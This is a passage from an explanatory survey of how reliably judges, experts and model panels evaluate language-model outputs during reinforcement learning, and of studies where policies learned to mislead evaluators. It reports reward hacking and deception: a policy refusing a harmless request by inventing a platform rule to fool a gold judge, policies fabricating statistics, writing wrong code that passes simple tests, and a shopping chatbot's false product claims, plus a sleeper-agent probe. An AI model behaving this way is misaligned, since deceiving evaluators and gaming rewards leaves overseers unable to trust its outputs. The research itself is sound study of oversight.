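A reference that accepts wrong outputs can hide the judge's false positives if it makes the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose 200 outputs are wrong and the judge accepts 60 of them, a false positive rate (FPR) of 30%. The reference also accepts 40 of the 200. If the reference's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, about 12 of those 40 are among the judge's 60. The judge then accepts about 48 of the 160 outputs that the reference labels wrong, and the measured FPR is still about 30%. But if all 40 are among the judge's 60, the judge accepts only 20 of the 160, and the measured FPR falls to 12.5%.

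### Correcting the estimate with a small expert sample

Experts can correct both distortions by checking a sample from each combination of verdicts. In the example where the policy is right 80% of the time, the 1,000 outputs divide as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label: wrong | 132 | 148 |
| Reference label: correct | 648 | 72 |

Suppose experts check 50 outputs from each group. In the top row, they find that 23 of the 50 accepted outputs and 47 of the 50 rejected ones are truly wrong. In the bottom row, they find no wrong outputs. Applying these rates to the full groups gives about 61 wrong outputs that the judge accepted (132 × 0.46) and about 139 that it rejected (148 × 0.94). The corrected FPR is 61 / 200, or about 30%, compared with 47% before the correction.

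The largest group, the 648 outputs that both the judge and the reference accept, needs more checking. Finding no wrong outputs among 50 still allows an error rate of up to about 6%, which would mean 39 undetected mistakes and an FPR of 42%. If experts check 200 of these outputs and still find none wrong, the limit drops to 1.5% and the FPR to at most about 34%, leaving aside the uncertainty in the other groups. Experts should therefore spend much of their time on this group, because shared mistakes can only be there.

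The team should draw a new sample at each checkpoint, since the reference's error rates can also change as the policy's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi describe a related correction that adjusts training updates for a checker's known error rates. The correction worked when errors depended only on whether an answer was correct, but it failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels matched the model's typical mistakes.

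Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a model judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 400 expert labels without such a judge would still need at least 200 with it.

### Expert labels where no answer key exists

Experts are the strongest available reference for many open-ended tasks, but they may not agree with each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured expert agreement on research proposals in AI safety. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their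 scores. Each researcher spent 90 minutes on scoring and 60 minutes on discussion per 15 proposals, for a total of about 90 hours across the group.

The initial scores were almost useless as reference labels. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and about 80% when that researcher's two scores also differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark of 92 proposal pairs from such clear cases, and they estimate that other experts agree with its labels 77% of the time.

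Recordings of the discussions show why agreement was low. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time or discussion can fix such errors. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. There may be no correct label, particularly for the last group.

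Two experts who agree on 77% of the labels can each be right more often than that. If each expert is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.77 when $p$ is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match only about 87% of the labels, and a judge that matches 60% would be right about 64% of the time. If the experts share a mistaken view, their labels can be less accurate than this calculation suggests.

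Claude Fable 5 did best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, matching 60% of the labels. Almost all the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error was about 10 points for each model. Models that can't match expert preferences would make a poor reference for this task.

The models made some of their errors because they often focused on how well a proposal answered its original question, even though the instructions told judges not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy.

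A reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models used few tokens, too little for either to form a considered opinion. The schedule did allow ten minutes per proposal, so the experts labeled under a time limit, and longer study might well have improved agreement. The filtering is another drawback for tracking an evaluator, because it keeps the pairs that one expert found easy to rank, while a policy under training may produce mostly close cases.

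For some questions of research judgment, running the experiments gives a stronger reference than expert opinion, but it can take a lot of computation. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The study measured how much computation a model needed to reach the same result as a human expert. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't contradict the low scores on TASTE, because designing a series of experiments is a different task from choosing between written proposals.

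### Panels of models

A panel of models costs far less than experts, and a study of rubric-based rewards used a panel of three frontier models. The argument for panels is based on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. But language models learn from similar data and often make the same mistakes.

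Kohli measured the effect with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for outputs that share a prompt also applies to judges that share mistakes:

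$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

At this correlation, nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and even an unlimited number would carry only as much as 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. If the judges had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, so about one in eleven would be wrong if a team used them as reference labels. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that models correlations between judges beat majority voting on most benchmarks,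 but nobody has tested either approach during reinforcement learning.

Kohli's test was hard. People disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of the judges' "errors" were readings that many people shared. The judges are also no longer the strongest models. But the effective number of votes was similar, at 2.0, when the judges chose the better of two replies, which is closer to what evaluators do in training.

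When tracking an evaluator, the correlation between its errors and the panel's matters even more than the correlation within the panel. Suppose an evaluator accepts 30% of wrong outputs, a panel accepts 10%, and their errors on wrong outputs correlate at 0.39. The two then accept the same output in 8.4% of cases, compared with 3% if their errors were independent. The panel labels the other 90% of wrong outputs as wrong, and the evaluator accepts 24% of those (21.6/90), so its measured FPR is 24% instead of 30%. Choosing panel members from other developers may reduce this bias, but Kohli's judges came from seven families and still shared many errors.

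### A gold judge that the policy also fooled

Some experiments define one model's verdicts as correct, as early work on reward model overoptimisation did with "gold" reward models. This makes it practical to collect enough labels to train several evaluators and follow each through a long run. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. This judge scored replies to general user requests from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of these scores were used to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

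Some of the smaller judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then receiving rewards for scores close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps. They then had both the training judge and the gold judge score the policies' replies to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The exploitation was easy to see with non-reasoning judges. Most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold-judge scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Penalizing policies for moving away from the original model did not prevent it, nor did giving the judge a list of criteria written by the gold judge.

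With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. Judged by these scores alone, the experiment was a success.

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 training steps, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that platform rules prohibited writing text. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and invented a rule that prohibited exactly this request. The gold judge treated the invented rule as valid, found "no adversarial content" and gave the reply a 9. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of this policy's replies by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

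The gold judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks, because they had appeared in early trials. Liu and colleagues added more rules against this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it. The strategy also worked on a different judge with a different task. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each reply with one from a baseline model, the policy won 89.6% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so it may share some of the gold judge's weaknesses. The policies trained from the other two models did less well on this benchmark.

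Using the gold judge as the reference would have revealed the failure of the non-reasoning judges, because their scores diverged from the gold judge's. With the reasoning judges, the training judge and the gold judge both gave high scores to useless replies, so the training judge would have appeared accurate.

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict whether policies would exploit a judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 85.9. A second version of the smaller judge, trained without imitating the gold judge's reasoning, scored 85.1. Policies trained with this version visibly exploited it, and their gold scores fell.

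Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to produce policies that the gold judge rates highly. A plausible explanation for the high ratings is that imitation also passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so tricks that worked on the training judge worked on the gold judge too. Training a judge on another model's reasoning would help test this. The possibility of shared weaknesses is a reason not to use the model that taught an evaluator as the only reference for tracking it. People should also read some of the outputs that both models accept at each checkpoint, since even a non-expert can see that a refusal does not answer a harmless question about good habits.

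## Testing human judges before and after RLHF

A false claim about a long story, or a program that fails only on large inputs, is much harder for people to spot than a refusal to answer a question. In September 2024, Wen and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of whether RLHF makes such errors harder to catch. People made more mistakes when judging outputs that a model wrote after RLHF than when judging those it wrote before. The study appeared at ICLR 2025. At ICLR 2026, other researchers argued that much of the effect came from faults in the training setup.

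### Tasks and training rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined which answer was correct. The policy had to pick an answer and argue for it. In the second task, the policy wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles.

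Both policies were small models with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2-7B learned the reading task from 531 examples of answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned from reference programs for about 2,100 problems. These versions produced the "before" outputs. The researchers then trained them further with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

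The reading task had two runs, each with a different reward model. The task-specific model was trained on people's verdicts on 8,525 arguments about answers to reading questions. The general model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose the better of two replies.

In the programming run, the reward for passing the two simplest tests approximated students' judgment fairly well. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the students' own verdicts. True correctness correlated with their verdicts less strongly, at 0.49.

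### Evaluators, time limits and pay

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who always agreed with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students after excluding those who submitted verdicts in the style of ChatGPT or wrote invalid tests. The excluded people would probably have made more mistakes than those who stayed.

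Evaluators in the reading task had three minutes with the passage, the two answers and the model's argument. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in that time, which would require more than 1,000 words a minute, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant part of the passage or rely on the argument. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had written an output.

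A verdict in the reading task paid \$3 if it was correct and \$1.50 if not. Students' pay also depended on their stated confidence:

| Student's verdict | Stated confidence | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | \$9 |
| Correct | 75% | \$4 |
| Unsure | 50% | \$2 |
| Wrong | 75% | \$2 |
| Wrong | 100% | \$1 |

The researchers wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", but this scheme rewards overconfidence. A student who thinks a verdict has a 60% chance of being right can expect \$5.80 for claiming certainty and \$3.20 for claiming 75% confidence. Even a student who is purely guessing earns the most on average by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. For the main results, they counted an output as accepted if the person judging it was more than 50% confident that it was correct, so "unsure" counted as rejection.

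### Error rates before and after training

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Both versions of the model were right on 100 of these, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The researchers then reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval and error rates for the natural mix of questions.

They calculated the false positive rate (FPR) only on questions where both versions were wrong, so that differences between questions would not distort the result. This leaves at most about 100 questions for each comparison.

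| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| FPR, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value of paired test across evaluators | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

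The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three runs, so the higher approval did not reflect better answers. If that share had stayed exactly the same, it would also be possible to calculate from the approval and error rates which kind of mistake increased. Accepting one more wrong output raises both rates equally, while rejecting one more correct output raises the error rate and lowers approval by the same amount. The rise in wrongly accepted outputs would therefore be half the sum of the two changes. Subtracting the change in approval from the change in error rate and halving the result would give the rise in wrongly rejected outputs.

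With the general reward, the share of all outputs that people wrongly accepted rose by about 8 percentage points, and the share they wrongly rejected fell by 1 point. In programming, wrong acceptances rose by about 14 points and wrong rejections did not change. With the task-specific reward, wrong acceptances rose by 10.8 points and wrong rejections by 4.8 points. People in that run also became worse at recognising correct answers, which accounts for almost a third of the additional errors.

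An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin between the two answers. If about half the policy's answers were correct, Youden's $J$ was roughly −0.17, and a policy that learned from these verdicts would tend to get worse. With 250 questions, though, sampling error alone is about six points in either direction, so the true error rate may be only slightly above 50%, which would still be poor for people who could read the passage.

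Each comparison has only two measurements, one before RLHF and one after, so the results don't show when during training the FPR rose.

### Checks on the evaluators

A few gullible evaluators could have produced the rise, so Wen and colleagues calculated each person's error rate before and after RLHF. In each of the three comparisons, most people got worse, including nine of the ten students in the programming comparison. However, the paired test for programming only just met the usual 5% threshold. If the programming FPR came from 100 independent verdicts, the rise of 18.3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The real margin is probably wider, because ten students supplied all the verdicts.

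Reduced effort on the later outputs doesn't explain the result. In the reading task, people used the full three minutes for both versions. Students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. But the readers had reached their time limit and the students were close to their ten-minute limit, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors people would have caught with more time.

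Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on true correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The FPR increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Comparing against such a policy helps separate the effect of the reward from other effects of training.

Part of the difference on the reading task arose because the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so nothing in training made the arguments better. Evaluators found them unconvincing and often answered "unsure", which counted as rejection and kept the FPR low. The programming result is more informative because students became more confident about those programs and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

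### How wrong outputs became more convincing

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' written explanations of their verdicts to find out what had changed. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical. One question asked about the finances of open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The earlier version defended the wrong answer with a vague and circular argument about lower costs. The trained version cited studies with exact figures, such as a gain of \$1.7 billion a year for the British economy, and an evaluator accepted its argument because of these statistics.

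The trained model also argued more consistently. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes obvious. After training, it kept to one answer and quoted passages from the story that seemed to support it. Even someone who looks up these passages will find it hard to tell that they are misleading, because the words are in the text. The remaining reasoning errors were also subtler, such as a plausible but false explanation of why something had happened.

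In programming, wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the student's tests. These tests were not used in training, so the policy had learned to write wrong programs that pass simple tests in general. In one example, a student rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of them but passed every test the student tried.

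The style of the programs contributed to this. The earlier program in that example had a separate function for each part of the job, so the student could see which function contained the error. The trained model put everything into nested loops. On average, its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more branching paths. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on running tests, and the trained model's programs did well on those.

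The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as code that reads beyond the end of a list. Fixing these mistakes improves a program but also removes an easy clue that it is wrong. FPR can therefore rise partly because the programs have improved, if the policy fixes the obvious faults and leaves the subtle ones.

### A probe that failed to find the errors

If people can't see that an output is wrong, a detector that uses the model's internal activations might help. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that Anthropic researchers had tested on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its prompt. The method uses two short texts in which a model is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's activations on one text from those on the other gives a direction.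 The detector measures how far the activations on a new output lie along that direction.

This detector had an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the activations and testing many settings, but even the best setting did little better than chance on their own model.

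Reporting the best of many settings usually overstates a detector's performance, so this result is a clear failure for the method. It doesn't show that every probe would fail. A sleeper agent writes bad code in response to a specific trigger, so its activations plausibly differ a great deal between good and bad outputs. A model that has learned a programming style that passes simple tests may have no internal signal for a probe to detect when a particular program is wrong.

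### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a poster at ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the claim that ordinary RLHF had produced these outputs. They had planned to build on the study and began by repeating its reading task with the general reward model. Training with the original code gave a similar result, with the reward rising and true accuracy falling slightly.

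They then noticed that each of their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model already answered B in 88.5% of cases before reinforcement learning. A policy that always gives the same letter isn't choosing its answer based on the story.

A likely reason is that, during reinforcement learning, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o's answer was no in 86 to 88% of cases. Its assessment is reasonably credible because it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full story.

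The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Because the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, making arguments more persuasive was almost the only way to increase the reward. This would explain why the trained model invented evidence so fluently.

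The programming run had similar but milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit could have favoured dense programs, which are harder for people to read. But they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result, and they did not rerun that experiment.

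### The corrected run and its ablation

To test their explanation, Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading task with the general reward model and made three changes:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full story.
- Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B, which cannot take in stories of this length.
- The policy reasoned first and gave its answer at the end, and the reward model received new instructions for checking the argument against the story.

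This time reward and true accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% before reinforcement learning to 72% after, compared with about 52% and 50% in the original study. The policy also stopped giving the same letter every time. Some of the gain during training may have come from learning the format, since accuracy dipped early on, when many responses ran out of space before giving an answer. But a policy that only learned the format would end up near 50%, so most of the final advantage over guessing must come from better answers.

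The three changes were made together, so the researchers ran an ablation, which removes one change to see what it contributed. They cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new model and the new prompts. Accuracy fell back almost to the level of guessing, which shows how much the full story had helped, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

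This result weakens the simplest version of the critique. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing story text. If that were right, removing the text again should have brought the pattern back. Unless the difference was chance, the older model or the older prompts must have contributed too. The researchers could not do a further run to separate the effects of the model and the prompts, because each run took about three days on eight A100 chips.

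The ablation also defined exploitation narrowly, requiring true accuracy to fall. In the original study, accuracy hardly changed, and the main finding was that people accepted more of the wrong answers. A policy whose accuracy stays near 50% can still learn to write more convincing arguments for its wrong answers. Only human tests could show whether this happened in the ablation, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat them for any of their runs. The corrected run's policy was right far more often, but without human tests we can't tell whether its remaining mistakes were easier or harder for people to spot than the original ones.

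### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers answered that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to know what happens when supervision is imperfect. They compared their trained policies to model organisms, which are models built to study a particular problem. They had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They considered misleading people to be far enough removed from the flawed reward to count as unintended, and they described intention as a matter of degree.

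They defended the two omissions separately. They argued that hiding the story from the reward model imitated a person who has no time to check a long source, and that earlier studies of AI debate had also limited judges' access to the text. They also argued that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still do it.

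The first defence is partly convincing, because people often approve an answer without checking its source. But even a hurried evaluator can look up a suspicious quotation, which this reward model could not do. The critics also pointed out that judges in the earlier debate work had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The defence of shortened inputs is weaker, because a developer may have to accept hurried evaluators but has little reason to train a model on questions it usually can't answer. Wen and colleagues also presented their method as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with studies that used rewards designed for exploitation. As the critics noted, the paper did not mention that the stories had been shortened or hidden, so readers could not judge how standard the pipeline was.

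### Disputed and undisputed findings

The critique concerns how the outputs were produced and does not challenge people's verdicts on them. Under a time limit, screened evaluators who did not know which version they were judging accepted a larger share of the trained models' wrong outputs. That finding would stand even if the training code had many errors. It shows that a human evaluator's error rate on one set of outputs may not hold for another, even when the questions are the same.

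The dispute is about how often, and how strongly, ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the original experiment shows much about standard training with paid annotators, and think the experiment's faults probably inflated the effect.

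The reading results are statistically stronger than the programming results, with 35 evaluators and p-values of 0.003, but they come from the runs with the most serious faults. The programming run had milder faults, but only ten students took part and the p-value was 0.049. The most useful follow-up would repeat the human test on outputs from a corrected run, with several checkpoints and more programmers.

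### Later studies with people

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether preference training makes a model more persuasive. They measured the views of 835 people in the United States on ten political questions before and after the participants read short texts. One group read neutral texts, another read arguments by GPT-4, and the other three read arguments from successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first version was trained on conspiracy websites, mainly so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text. The second was also trained on examples of persuasive arguments, and the third was trained further on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments.

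The examples of persuasive writing increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained version. Preference training added another 0.03. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error on the 0.03 is roughly 0.2, so the experiment rules out a large effect from preference training but not a modest one.

Dalmiere and colleagues used a method that learns from a fixed set of argument pairs. With PPO, the policy would have written new arguments during training and been rewarded for the successful ones, so their policy had less opportunity to discover new ways to persuade. The political questions also had no correct answers. A person who changes their mind about the future of the penny has not made an error, so the experiment provides no false positive rate.

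*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of shopping advice, is closer to the disputed question, although a model played the evaluator during training. It trained a chatbot to help customers choose between three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer, chose a product and rated the conversation before finding out whether the product was suitable.

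The researchers scored each outcome separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. As training progressed, the customer's satisfaction rose steadily while the average outcome fell below zero, meaning the simulated customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the available televisions had 8K resolution, when none did.

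Here the policy had the information it needed to answer truthfully, unlike the policy that read shortened stories. It still learned to make false claims because its evaluator couldn't check them. The same thing happened with Llama-3-8B in simulated restaurant and course recommendations, so a newer model does not always prevent the problem. But the simulated customer had no access to the product details, whereas the people in the reading experiment could search the passage.

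Liang and colleagues then had the customer see a simulated outcome of the purchase, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, before rating the chatbot. Satisfaction and outcomes now improved together during training. In an online study with real people, participants also made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained this way. These results don't show how often people recognised a false claim when they read one.

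## Testing human judges when a model is trained for correct or checkable answers

People can also get worse at judging a model's solutions when the model is rewarded only for correct final answers. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, July 2024) reports on a model that OpenAI trained this way to solve grade-school mathematics problems. People judged solutions from three points in the training run, and they were slower and less accurate on those from the trained model than on those from the start of training.

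### How correct solutions became unreadable

The model came from the GPT-4 family. Before reinforcement learning, it received light training on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations, so its first solutions resembled ordinary worked examples. It then trained with PPO, the algorithm Wen and colleagues used. A program checked only the final answer against the answer key.

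The model learned to solve far more problems, but its solutions grew longer because it worked through each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. At about 8,000 steps, they reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

In this run, a wrong answer earned no reward however convincing it looked, so training did not favour mistakes that people overlook. But the reward ignored the steps before the answer, and only a small penalty for moving away from the original model limited how much the style of those steps changed. An evaluator outside the training loop can therefore become less accurate even when the reward has almost no errors.

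### Human accuracy at three checkpoints

Kirchner and colleagues sampled solutions from the starting model and from the policy at steps 3,000 and 7,000, taking up to one correct and one wrong solution per problem from each version. The full study, which also included models from the checkability training described below, collected 15,983 judgments from 75 evaluators. The researchers excluded four people whose accuracy was no better than guessing.

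Each person was randomly assigned a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions from every version. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Nobody worked for more than four hours in total, which limited learning and fatigue. Pay depended on completing the work, and people did not find out whether their verdicts were right.

People could reliably tell correct from wrong solutions by the starting model. Their accuracy fell noticeably on solutions from the trained model, and they took longer on the ones they judged correctly. The paper charts these results without giving the values. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions.

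The decline was largest on problems that the model could not reliably solve. People most need to check the answers to these problems because the model often gets them wrong. A less accurate evaluator does less harm on problems that the model nearly always solves.

The choice of problems may have contributed to the decline. The study excluded problems for which it had only correct or only wrong solutions, about a third of the problems in each round when the researchers drew 128 solutions. As a policy improves, more easy problems are excluded, so the remaining ones are harder on average. Comparing problems with similar success rates only partly corrects for this, because a problem that the trained model solves half the time is probably harder than one that the starting model solves half the time.

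### Which errors increased

The charts combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether people accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more correct ones. Suppose people accepted 15% of wrong solutions throughout, while the share of correct solutions they rejected rose from 15% to 43%. The overall error rate in a balanced sample would rise from 15% to 29%, again nearly double, even though people accepted wrong solutions at the same rate.

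The reference labels make such a rise in rejections plausible. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key, but people were instructed to judge the whole solution. Someone following those instructions could reject an unintelligible solution with the right answer, and the rejection would count as an error. People were also told to be lenient about language, which may have reduced the problem. Experts could settle the question by grading the reasoning and the answer separately on a sample of solutions from each checkpoint.

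For this reason, Wen and colleagues' study is stronger evidence that people accept more wrong outputs after training, but this study is stronger evidence that judging became harder overall, because it had more evaluators and showed each of them a random mix of early and late solutions.

### What 45 seconds can show

At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 180 words in 45 seconds. The paper's sample task, about the combined weight of several animals, is longer than that. People were told that they might not finish reading and should guess if time ran out. When a model starts to solve each problem in several ways, people can check a smaller share of its solution in the time they have.

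The test therefore shows that people judge the later solutions less accurately when they have a short, fixed time for each one. Correct verdicts also took longer, which shows that the later solutions took more work to check. The time limit hides how much more, because someone who would have needed two minutes either guessed correctly within 45 seconds or was counted as wrong.

The test does not show that people would have missed the errors with more time. These were grade-school problems, so an adult with enough time could solve most of them independently and compare answers, even if the model's solution was confusing. Few evaluators could do this for research mathematics or a large computer program, and more time might help them less. The test lacked a second group with several minutes to judge the same solutions. If the gap between early and late solutions disappeared for that group, the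 later solutions would merely take longer to check.

### Later tests with model readers

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran a related test on 40 types of puzzle, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. They removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and asked the reader to infer it, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as self-contained if the two answers matched. After training for correctness alone, a small model's reasoning became less self-contained on 17 of the 40 types.

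The reasoning failed in a different way on puzzles that involved rotating and cropping a grid of numbers. The model got better at the task while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues found that training the model to answer immediately worked about as well on such tasks, so it had little need for the written steps. Where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably became more self-contained. Training for correctness therefore doesn't always make solutions harder to follow. Measuring how self-contained the reasoning is also differs from measuring evaluator accuracy, since a reader can reconstruct a wrong answer from clear reasoning without noticing that it is wrong.

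*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 finished models and found a weak trend in the same direction. Two small models read the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning, then tried to finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39), but there were large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate models, wrote the most helpful reasoning. The comparison used only reasoning that led to correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the small models would have noticed mistakes.

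### How checkability training works

Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by rewarding solutions that a much weaker model could check. The strong model, called the prover, writes the solutions, and the weak model, called the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

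If the prover simply tried to raise the verifier's score, it could learn to exploit the verifier. The researchers therefore had the prover look for such exploits on purpose, so that the verifier could learn from them. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the misleading role, which the paper calls "sneaky", it should write a wrong solution that convinces the verifier. Each round of training has the following steps:

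1. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher. In the opening round, all the solutions come from the original prover.
2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems, in both roles, and the verifier scores them.
3. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of solutions that suit the prover's role and convince the verifier. In the main run, this continues until the misleading solutions score as high as the helpful ones.
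4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, and both models return to their original weights.

Because of the last step, only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. A trick that worked in one round is labelled as wrong in that data, so the prover has to find another.

The reward in step 3 depends on $V'$, the verifier's score minus the average score for the same problem and role:

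| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role, score above average | $+V'$ | $-V'$ |
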